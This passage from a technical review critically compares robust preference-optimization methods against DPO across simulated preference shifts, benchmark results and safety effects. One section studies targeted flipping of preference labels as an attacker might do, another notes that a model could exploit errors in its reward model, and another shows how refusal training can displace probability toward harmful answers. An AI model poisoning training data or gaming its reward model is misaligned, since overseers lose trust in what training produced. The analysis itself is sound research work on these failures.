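Changing α reverses a preference only when the two emotion scores favor different continuations. Suppose continuation A scores 0.3 higher than B on fear and 0.5 lower on anger. A leads by 0.22 at α = 0.1 and trails by 0.10 at α = 0.5. If the differences in the two scores were independent and normal with the same spread, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 would reverse 21% of pairs, and raising it to 0.9 would reverse 43%. Under these assumptions, the extreme settings resemble a population whose tastes are unrelated to the annotators' rather than opposite to them.

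DPO did best when the test mix was close to the training mix and got much worse as the mix moved toward anger. WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable across the range and beat DPO under shift. Xu and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of values.

A stable curve can also mean that a model learned less. Suppose the starting model's text scores 0.2 on both emotions before preference training, so its reward is 0.2 at every α. If DPO raises fear to 0.7 and lowers anger to 0.05, its reward is 0.635 at α = 0.1 and 0.115 at α = 0.9. The starting model therefore beats DPO under the large shift. A robust method that changes the model less than DPO does would fall between the two. Separating this effect from robustness requires the starting model's curve, but the comparison covers only the three trained models.

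The labels may also be noisier than the design suggests. The main text describes sampling them from the Bradley–Terry model, while the appendix describes picking the winner directly by score. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted averages for two continuations differ by at most 1, and sampling would give the better one at most a 73% chance of winning. For a difference of 0.2, the chance is 55%. If the labels were sampled, the test combined a change in preferences with a lot of label noise, and a method could have done better by handling either.

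### Scoring on objectives outside the training mix

For a larger test, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 qualities, such as honesty and verbosity, and combines the scores into one number. In each run, they trained the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA on labels based on two equally weighted qualities and tested it on five scores. They count three of the five as unseen in training, but this is correct only for the run that trained on correctness and helpfulness. All five were new for the run on truthfulness and complexity, and four were new for the run on helpfulness (UltraFeedback's version) and coherence.

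KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five scores in every run, including the scores used for training, where protection against a shift should lower performance or at best leave it unchanged. Training length may explain part of this. All models trained for four epochs, and in the leaderboard runs on the same model, DPO was already past its best after two.

In another set of runs, they trained on two qualities at equal weight and tested at weights from 0 to 1. With honesty and complexity, both robust methods clearly beat DPO at both ends of the range. With helpfulness and coherence, WDPO was especially robust. If the two qualities varied independently, moving all the weight to one would reverse a quarter of the preferences. But scores for helpfulness and coherence probably rise and fall together, which would make reversals much rarer.

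In addition, ArmoRM both labeled the training pairs and scored the results. A model that learns to exploit an error in ArmoRM scores higher on this test, even on qualities outside its training mix, because a single network produces all 19 scores.

### Clusters, synonyms and a second emotion test

Jian and Yang extended the emotion test to four kinds of shift. They sampled eight continuations for each prompt and paired the best with the worst under a reward with 20% weight on anger. Then they changed the test data in four ways:

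- For a group shift, they gave equal shares in the test to their six clusters of pairs, which have very unequal shares in training.
- For a prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, using a list of six words (feel, happy, sad, angry, afraid, love).
- For a preference shift, they raised the weight on anger from 20% to 80%.
- For a combined shift, they made all three changes at once.

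These simulated shifts each leave out much of what happens in deployment. Changing the proportions of existing clusters adds no new topics. Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change a prompt's language, its length or what the user is asking for. Changing the weight on anger changes the preferences a classifier simulates, but every member of the simulated population still has the same preferences.

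Of the simulated shifts, the group shift suits KLDPO best because it reweights existing kinds of examples. Moving from the training shares to equal shares takes a KL radius of about 0.32, if nothing changes within the clusters. However, the rerun includes WDPO, Dr. DPO and DPO but not KLDPO.

The experiments measured the percentage of test pairs that each model ordered correctly, averaged over three runs. Under the combined shift, WDPO scored 84.2% and DPO 82.6% on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. On the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, DPO scored 87.4%, WDPO 86.7% and Dr. DPO 85.5%. Judging by the spread between runs, WDPO's lead over DPO on Qwen is nearly three times its standard error, and its deficit on LLaMA is smaller than its standard error.

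A method that protects against a shift should gain more accuracy over DPO with the shift than without it. The table shows these gains and losses in percentage points.

| Model (parameters) | Method | No shift | Average over the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | WDPO | −2.0 | +1.4 |
| | Dr. DPO | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| | TPO | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (1 billion) | WDPO | −1.2 | −0.8 |
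| | Dr. DPO | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| | TPO | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | TPO | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | TPO | +5.3 | +5.2 |

On the smaller Qwen model, WDPO does worse on familiar data and better on shifted data, as the theory predicts. TPO's gains on both Qwen models also come mostly under shift. But on both LLaMA models, TPO gains at least as much without shift, so it is probably a better way to train on this dataset rather than a protection against shift. Dr. DPO's losses are less surprising, because this part of the experiment contains no label errors for it to discount.

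The shifts were also mild for the LLaMA models. DPO's accuracy on the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 88.8% to 86.9% when the weight on anger rose from 20% to 80%. If the anger and fear scores varied independently, that change would reverse the preference on about a third of random pairs, and accuracy would drop far more. The two scores therefore probably rise together in this data, so the new weighting changed few of the simulated preferences.

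### Poisoned labels

Jian and Yang also flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and kept the test data clean. In one version they chose the pairs at random, and in the other they flipped the pairs with the largest reward difference, as an attacker might.

Every method got worse as the share of flipped labels rose. Under random flips, rDPO did best, which fits its design, and TPO generally beat DPO and stayed close to Dr. DPO. When the flips targeted the clearest pairs, Dr. DPO did well at low rates, but TPO did best at higher rates.

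A rough calculation suggests why the targeted attack is worse. If the scores of the eight continuations were normally distributed, the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps would account for about 51% of the total reward difference. Every pair has equal weight at the start of training, so the wrong labels would cancel the right ones almost exactly. A random attack at the same rate reverses only 40% of the reward difference. Dr. DPO discounts labels that contradict what the model has learned, so once the model learns mostly the reversed pattern from the clearest pairs, the method begins to discount the correct labels.

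The tuning may have favored some methods. Jian and Yang chose each method's setting on clean validation data, and they tried error rates for rDPO only up to 20%, although up to 40% of labels were flipped. They also left out cDPO, whose label smoothing matches TPO's label penalty on every pair with a positive margin, so we can't tell from the test whether the worst-case derivation adds anything to label smoothing.

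### A leaderboard of abilities

The best-known results for KLDPO come from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six benchmarks. Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2 and used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst as a training pair. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 raised the IFEval score from 62% to 75% and the MATH score from 3% to 22%, but the MuSR score fell from 44% to 36%.

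None of these tests involves a population whose preferences changed. IFEval checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, mostly about format. MATH consists of competition problems, and the other four cover knowledge and reasoning. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) describes instruction following as related to human preferences, and reports that scores on BBH, another of the six, correlate strongly with those preferences. A correlation across many models doesn't mean that BBH scores and human preference for a model's answers rise together when that model is fine-tuned. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), scores on the older version of the leaderboard dipped late in training while scores rose on AlpacaEval, in which an automated judge compares answers.

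The two largest gains are on tests that are sensitive to format. According to Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, MATH counts an answer only if it matches exactly. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 4% on the hardest algebra problems after DPO and 42% to 44% after KLDPO. Its scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differed by only 4 points. If DPO had made the model much worse at mathematics, it would probably have reduced its general knowledge more too, so DPO may have changed how the model presents its answers, though the published scores can't confirm this.

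MuSR's three subtasks offer two, five and three choices, so guessing gives about 34%. The DPO model beat guessing by 10 points, but the KLDPO models scored 34% and 36%, losing almost all of that advantage.

### Two baselines that disagree

Jian and Yang ran the same six benchmarks on the same LLaMA models, and their ordinary DPO scored far higher than Xu and colleagues' did. Neither paper lists the models' scores before preference training, which would be the natural way to judge between the two results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) collected these scores from the leaderboard. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent.

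| Test | Before training | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | DPO, Jian and Yang | TPO, label radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 79 | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| MATH | 19 | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| MuSR | 39 | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38 | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| BBH | 51 | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| GPQA | 27 | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

KLDPO's scores are close to those of the starting model and of Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO. The DPO baseline that KLDPO beat is the outlier. On IFEval, that baseline lost 17 points compared with the starting model and KLDPO lost 4, so KLDPO's 13-point lead comes entirely from losing less. On MATH, avoiding such a loss accounts for 16 points of KLDPO's 19-point lead.

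This is even clearer in the 3-billion-parameter model. All six of KLDPO's scores are within 2 points of the untrained model's, while DPO dropped from 74 to 55 on IFEval and from 17 to 8 on MATH. KLDPO may hardly have changed this model. At τ = 0.005 a few pairs can dominate each batch, so the gradient's direction may vary a lot between steps and the steps may partly cancel. Measuring the KL divergence between the trained and starting models would show how much KLDPO changed the model.

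Comparisons with the untrained model need some caution because the leaderboard scores come from a different evaluation run, and the setup can change scores a lot. For example, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* lists 48% on IFEval for an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 74.08%, probably because the prompts had a different format. Still, the untrained model's scores agree with Jian and Yang's on nearly every test, and a difference in setup would not explain why DPO and KLDPO differ within one paper.

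### Was the gain protection from overtraining?

Training a model past its best point would cause this kind of damage, and reweighting is not the only way to protect against it. To account for this, Xu and colleagues compared their methods with DPO stopped after two epochs. They also report results for the 1-billion-parameter model after four and six epochs of DPO. Between the second and sixth epochs, its scores on BBH and MATH each fell by 2 points, and its IFEval score stayed at 48%.

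The earliest reported checkpoint is from the second epoch, and much of the drop in IFEval scores had already happened by then. The untrained 1-billion-parameter model scores 57%. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scores 79%, and with DPO it scored 62% after two epochs and 53% after four, which suggests that its score had been falling from the start. Two epochs was the best duration reported, but one epoch or less might have been better.

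Fine-tuning an instruction-following model can lower its IFEval score before it affects anything else. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward more conversational answers cut its IFEval score from 74.1 to 65.0 and changed each of the other five scores by less than half a point. That pattern does not account for the collapse on MATH.

The two training recipes differ in several ways, but in both, the model generated the responses and ArmoRM chose the best and the worst.

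| | Xu and colleagues | Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
| β | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Epochs | 2 | 1 |

(The appendix of the KLDPO paper gives eight epochs for the LLaMA models. Perhaps the runs followed an eight-epoch schedule and the scores come from earlier checkpoints.)

Given these numbers, overtraining in the sense of too many steps seems an unlikely explanation. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts, so two epochs are about 160 updates, compared with about 940 for one epoch of UltraFeedback. Jian and Yang's DPO model kept its abilities even though their learning rate was also ten times higher, so their UltraFeedback runs could have moved each parameter about 60 times as far, or 15 times if the HelpSteer2 runs really lasted eight epochs.

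The recipe of Xu and colleagues is more aggressive mainly because it uses a lower β, 0.01 instead of 0.1. At the lower value, the log-ratio gap must be ten times as large before DPO's push on a pair fades, so training keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already orders correctly. If that caused the damage, raising β would be a simpler fix than reweighting, but neither paper includes a run of ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 with the rest of that recipe unchanged.

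The difference in prompts probably matters less. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), DPO raised the MATH score of Apertus, another model with 8 billion parameters, from 4.5% to 6.1% with HelpSteer data and to 8.7% with UltraFeedback. The 2.6-point gap between the datasets is much smaller than the 16.5-point gap between the two LLaMA baselines. But Apertus had little mathematical ability to lose, since its score was already low before DPO.

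DPO variants that don't address distribution shift also change these scores. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested several on the same leaderboard, starting from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, DPO did well on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, while the alternatives IPO and CPO did better on MATH and GPQA.

### Do other comparisons agree?

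On the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, Jian and Yang compared four methods using the same data and training schedule. Their average scores on the leaderboard were 28.3 for DPO, 28.0 for WDPO, 28.8 for TPO and 29.0 for Dr. DPO. On IFEval, WDPO scored 3.4 points below DPO, whereas Xu and colleagues found it 1 to 4 points above. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

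Dr. DPO has the highest leaderboard average, but with the same model it was the least accurate method on the emotion test. The other three methods rank in the same order on both tests, with TPO first, then DPO, then WDPO. A trainer who chose TPO for its accuracy on the emotion test would therefore lose only 0.2 points on the leaderboard.

KLDPO has some independent support. In a comparison by Sahu and Wells, it beat DPO by 2.0 to 2.5 points at ordering Anthropic's preference pairs. That gain is much smaller than the 13 points on IFEval, but it is on a measure of preferences.

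Some later papers test other things. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) compares its method with rDPO, Dr. DPO, cDPO and IPO on safety data, but does not include KLDPO or WDPO. It uses β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method, which makes the runs comparable but may favor methods that suit those values. Wu, Qian and colleagues corrupted rankings without changing the population.

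### What a sound test would hold fixed

The conflicts above suggest what an experiment has to control before it can credit a gain to robustness:

1. Every method should start from the same model, and the starting model's own scores should appear beside the results. A method that changes nothing would then be easy to spot.
2. Every method should train on the same pairs, and a different judge should score the results.
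3. Each method, including ordinary DPO, should get its own β and learning rate, with an equal number of tuning runs.
4. The researchers should fix the stopping rule in advance. It would help to compare models at an equal KL divergence from the starting model as well, because that separates a better direction of training from a shorter distance.
5. The test should include no shift, a small shift and a large one, and nobody should use the shifted data to choose the radius.
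6. Several runs with different random seeds should show how much of each difference is chance.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which studies how to choose the comparisons that people label, meets several of these conditions. Its DPO runs share the starting model, the optimizer settings, the rule for choosing the final checkpoint and the evaluation groups. It tests the models on personas held out of training and reports results for both the average user and the lower tail. With these controls, accuracy improves by 0.41% to 1.11% over the strongest baseline with the same labeling budget.

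The largest omission from these experiments is still real people. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three teams compared a baseline model with a version tuned with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, on prompts they had written. Team 1 preferred the tuned model in 35% of comparisons and Team 3 in 53%. The source of the prompts mattered even more. Team 2 preferred the tuned model on 72% of Team 1's prompts but on only 31% of its own. Those two percentages each rest on about 50 comparisons, so they are uncertain by about 13 points either way, but the 41-point gap between them is much larger.

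The teams could also answer that both responses failed. Team 1 did so in 31% of comparisons and Team 3 in 11%. The simulations can't represent a population that rejects both responses, because a reward model always scores one response higher, which makes it the winner.

Preference data from real groups already exist. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) scores models on held-out human preference pairs from SHP, a dataset built from votes in online communities, and reports errors of about half a point. Training on some communities and testing on the others would produce a real shift in preferences instead of a simulated one. The test set would have to be fairly large, though. Detecting a gain of 1.6 points at 85% accuracy, about the size of WDPO's lead on Qwen, takes roughly 8,000 held-out pairs if the two models make independent errors. Scoring both models on the same pairs lowers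 that number, and having many pairs from each voter raises it.

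## Whether robustness to shifted data reduces harmful output

A model can rank held-out pairs better than before and still write more harmful answers, because choosing between two given responses is a different task from writing a new one. Yet safety is a large part of the case for robust DPO. Xu and colleagues warn of catastrophic failures when users' preferences differ from the annotators', and Jian and Yang call the mismatch a critical challenge for safe deployment. For KLDPO, getting from a lower worst-case loss to fewer harmful answers takes four steps:

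1. The shift that happens in deployment lies in the ambiguity set.
2. The harmful answers that the model might write appear in the recorded pairs.
3. Those pairs have a high loss, so training gives them extra weight.
4. Ranking the recorded responses better makes the model less likely to write harmful text.

### Whether the data contain the danger

The ambiguity set rarely prevents robust training from covering a known danger. If questions about that danger make up 1% of the training pairs and 5% of the questions in deployment, an ambiguity set with a KL radius of 0.042 includes the shift. But no KL radius is large enough to include questions about a danger that is absent from the training data.

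A dangerous prompt can teach the model what to avoid only if its pair of answers includes a harmful one. Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt for their leaderboard runs, but only two for the runs on pairs of ArmoRM qualities. Suppose the starting model answers a dangerous request harmfully once in 100 attempts. Ten samples then include a harmful answer for about 10% of such requests, and two samples for about 2%. The other pairs compare two safe answers, so reweighting them can't teach the model what to avoid. Rare harmful answers still matter in deployment, since a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

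### A thousand pairs, ten of them about a danger

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, ten of which are about mixing cleaning products. In these ten, annotators correctly preferred a response warning that the mixture gives off toxic gas over one recommending it. In the other 990, they preferred the more direct answer. Training therefore teaches the model to be direct, which also makes it more likely to recommend the mixture. Partway through training, the 990 pairs have a margin of 2, and the ten pairs about cleaning products have a margin of −2.

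In ordinary DPO, the ten pairs have 1% of the weight and supply 7% of the total push. Under KLDPO at τ = 1, they have 7% of the weight and supply 36% of the push. If training stops after a few epochs, that could decide whether the model learns the exception. (About a quarter of all batches of 128 would contain none of the ten pairs.)

Suppose the annotators mislabeled four of the ten pairs, marking the recommendation as the better answer. The table shows the combined push of the ten pairs toward the warning, with weights scaled to average 1. A negative number is a push toward the recommendation.

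| Labels on the ten pairs | Answer that training has favored so far | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Recommendation | 8.8 | 61 |
| All correct | Warning | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Four wrong | Recommendation | 4.8 | 37 |
| Four wrong | Warning | −2.8 | −25 |

KLDPO pushes the model harder than DPO does toward labels that contradict what it has learned. If the model has learned the wrong answer, reweighting corrects it faster, even when four labels are wrong, because the correctly labeled pairs have the high losses. But the wrong labels have the high losses if the model has learned the right answer, and KLDPO then pushes it toward the toxic mixture almost nine times as hard as DPO does.

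If the model treats the ten pairs alike and no other pairs affect them, the pushes eventually balance at a 60% probability that the warning is preferred under DPO, and 55% under KLDPO. At β = 0.1, DPO then multiplies the odds of the warning by 58 relative to the reference policy, and KLDPO multiplies them by 7.6. So when some labels are wrong, reweighting can help early in training and hurt later.

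Reweighting also can't do much if the model can't distinguish the danger from an ordinary question, because a single preference for directness then applies to all 1,000 pairs. Even with correct labels, that preference settles at a margin of 4.6 under DPO and 2.3 under KLDPO, so the model learns to favor the recommendation under both.

### A high loss does not mean a dangerous answer

KLDPO identifies hard pairs by their loss, which depends only on how the model has changed since training began. Every pair therefore starts with a loss of 0.69, whether the reference policy almost always writes the harmful answer or almost never does.

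Suppose the reference policy recommends the toxic mixture nine times as often as it warns against it, and gives no other answer. With β = 0.1, training raises the log-ratio gap to 2. The loss falls to 0.60, but the model still recommends the mixture 55% of the time. A pair of harmless poems on which training has changed nothing has a loss of 0.69, so it gets more weight.

A trainer who knows which pairs concern a danger can weight them directly. Xu and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues (2022) with a similar method for reward models, which weights the losses by whether the topic is harmlessness or helpfulness. In the example, a fixed weight of 7.4 on each of the ten pairs gives them the same 7% share as KLDPO does. With four wrong labels, the fixed weight also speeds up the errors, but the model settles at 60%, as it does with DPO, instead of KLDPO's 55%. GRPO and TPO could do something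 similar by treating the danger as a group, but the weight would still depend on the group's loss.

TPO's label radius can leave harmful behavior in place because it limits how far training can move the odds from those of the reference policy. If the reference policy produces the harmful answer 99% of the time, the best policy at ρ = 0.05 and β = 0.5 still produces it 22% of the time. At β = 0.1, the limit is too high to matter.

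### How training to refuse can produce a harmful answer

DPO can also make a model less safe when the preference labels are correct. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, studies likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred response less likely while still ranking it above the rejected one. The lost probability goes to other responses, which can have the opposite meaning. The paper concludes that this can undo a model's alignment even when the model is being trained to refuse unsafe prompts. It attributes the displacement to preferred and rejected responses that are too similar, and supports this with theory and experiments.

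Suppose a model has three possible answers to a dangerous request: a brief refusal (50%), an emphatic refusal (49%) and a harmful answer (1%). The only recorded pair prefers the brief refusal to the emphatic one. Suppose also that training can change only how strongly the model refuses, and that the emphatic refusal has a strength of 2, the brief one 1 and the harmful answer 0. The easiest way to favor the brief refusal is then to make the model refuse less strongly.

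| Log-ratio gap | Brief refusal | Emphatic refusal | Harmful answer | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 78% | 10% | 12% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 69% | 3% | 28% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.47 |

The loss falls and the pair's ranking improves at every stage, but the preferred response gains at first and then loses most of its probability to an answer that appears in no pair. The example exaggerates the effect, because a real model has many more parameters and could learn to make the emphatic wording less likely without refusing less. It still suggests why safety data are exposed to the problem, since a model that already refuses most dangerous requests produces mainly pairs of refusals, as in the sampling calculation above.

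None of the ambiguity sets around recorded pairs addresses likelihood displacement. Xu and colleagues distinguish shifts that come from outside, such as drifting user preferences, from shifts that training causes by moving the model away from the policy that generated the data. Displacement is the second kind. A KL ball around the dataset can change the weight on the pair of refusals, but it can't add a pair that contains the harmful answer. TPO keeps the response pairs fixed, and Jian and Yang mention displacement only as a separate line of work on instability.

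### Whether weights on hard pairs make displacement worse

Whether robustness reduces harmful output probably depends on whether any recorded pair contains the harmful answer. Suppose one pair in ten prefers the brief refusal to the harmful answer, and the other nine compare the two refusals as before. Training on the nine pairs makes the model refuse less, and training on the tenth makes it refuse more. Under DPO at β = 0.5, these effects balance when the log-ratio gap between the two refusals is 4.4, and the model gives the harmful answer 62% of the time. KLDPO at τ = 1 gives more weight to the tenth pair, which has the highest loss, so the gap reaches only 2.2 and the model gives the harmful answer 14% of the time. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 treats the tenth pair as a likely error and gives it less weight, and the rate of harmful answers approaches 100%.

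Without that tenth pair, extra weight on hard pairs may do damage. The margin between two responses grows slowly when their features are close together, because most changes to the model affect both. For log-linear policies, if the responses in one pair are four times as far apart as those in another, the first pair's margin grows about 16 times as fast. Suppose the margins reach 1.6 and 0.1. KLDPO then gives the pair with similar responses 1.6 times the weight of the other at τ = 1 and 100 times the weight at τ = 0.1. According to *Unintentional Unalignment*, pairs with similar responses are the ones that cause displacement.

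However, KLDPO could reduce displacement on easy pairs, because displacement in the table grows with the gap and KLDPO takes weight away from pairs whose gaps are already large. It could increase displacement on hard pairs, and the calculation doesn't show which effect is larger. TPO's limit on the margin also restrains the gap, but only when the radius and β are both large. At ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the gap stops growing at 2.8, where the harmful answer in the example has a probability of 24%.

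Razin and colleagues recommend filtering the data. Their CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) measures how similar the model's internal representations of a pair's two responses are, and it effectively identifies the pairs that contribute to displacement. Removing pairs with a high length-adjusted score can prevent the unintended loss of alignment. A trainer could apply this filter first and then use worst-case weights on the remaining pairs, as DORO does after removing outliers. The filter would discard many pairs of similar refusals, so the remaining data might cover few dangerous topics unless the trainer collects pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

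In the emotion test, Jian and Yang dropped pairs whose reward scores differed by less than 0.02. This filter removes near-ties in quality, but it can miss pairs that are almost identical inside the model, such as two refusals with quite different scores.

### What the experiments measured

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jian and Yang report how often their models wrote harmful or toxic text or refused requests. In the KLDPO paper, Xu and colleagues left safety out of both the quality pairs they trained on and the five scores they report, even though their reward model, ArmoRM, includes a safety score among its 19 qualities and they mention safety as an example of an objective. In their emotion test, the shifted reward favors angrier text, so a high score is not evidence of safety.

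Among results on other measures, the most relevant to safety is the gain of about 5 points that Mandal and colleagues found for robust DPO on HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) Alignment. But the overall score mixes the three qualities, and a model can choose the harmless response of two without writing harmless responses itself. In the likelihood displacement example, the model would choose correctly between the two refusals every time. KLDPO's lead over DPO on Anthropic's dialogue pairs was also measured only by ranking recorded responses.

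Jian and Yang's worst-group results are relevant to rare dangers because a rare danger is a small group of pairs with its own pattern. The table shows the percentage of the worst group's pairs that each model ranked correctly, averaged over the four simulated shifts.

| Model | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| LLaMA 1B | 83.2 | 83.7 |

The full method improved results for the worst group by 4.7 points on the smaller Qwen model but by only 0.5 on the smaller LLaMA. Group weighting alone, the part designed to protect neglected groups, added 0.4 and 0.3 points on average across the unshifted test and the four shifts. Results often differed by 1 or 2 points between runs, so this is not a clear gain. Perturbing only the prompts added 4.5 points on Qwen. However, the groups are clusters of emotional texts that were not chosen for being dangerous.

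Dr. DPO's win rate tests more than ranking, because GPT-4 judged text that the models wrote. But a harmless answer can lose such a comparison because it is dull. The public health test also judges the model's output, in this case reward functions, and the possible harm is clear, since a bad function directs health workers' calls to the wrong mothers. Kim and colleagues compared the functions with each other but didn't measure which mothers would have missed a call.

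GRPO's language model test used opinion surveys rather than safety data. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* uses safety data but does not include KLDPO or WDPO.

A higher average safety score from a reward model also would not show that harmful answers had become rarer, because the average can rise even when they become more common. Suppose a harmful answer scores 5 points below an ordinary one. If harmful answers double from 1% to 2% and every other answer gains 0.1, the average still rises by about 0.05. Counting harmful answers requires a judge to mark each answer as harmful or not, and people to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

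### An experiment that would settle the matter

The conditions for a sound comparison of robust methods apply here too, including a shared starting model and separate tuning for each method. A test of harm also needs control over the dangerous pairs:

- **Data.** Take preference data with separate labels for harmlessness and helpfulness, such as PKU-SafeRLHF. Keep a few kinds of danger at 1% of the pairs and remove others entirely. In one version, flip 40% of the labels on the dangerous pairs.
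- **Methods.** Train with DPO, with DPO and a fixed extra weight on the dangerous pairs, and with KLDPO, WDPO, TPO and Dr. DPO. Run each with and without the CHES filter.
- **Prompts.** Test on the recorded dangers, the removed ones, and rewritten prompts designed to get around refusals. Add harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.
- **Measures.** Sample several answers per prompt and count the harmful ones. Record how often the model refuses harmless questions, since a model that refuses everything would have no harmful answers. Track the log-probability of the preferred responses as well, because a fall there while the ranking improves is the sign of displacement.

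For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 1,500 prompts per method if the rate of harmful answers drops from 5% to 3%, and about 4,700 if it drops from 1% to 0.5%.

KLDPO would have a safety benefit if it produced fewer harmful answers than DPO with a fixed extra weight, at the same refusal rate on harmless questions. If it only matched the fixed weight, it would be useful only for dangers the trainer hadn't thought to label. If it improved on the recorded dangers but not the removed ones, that would mean collecting more kinds of dangerous pairs matters more than the radius. If KLDPO ranked the dangerous pairs better than DPO but wrote more harmful answers, and the filter removed that increase, its extra weight would be worsening displacement.
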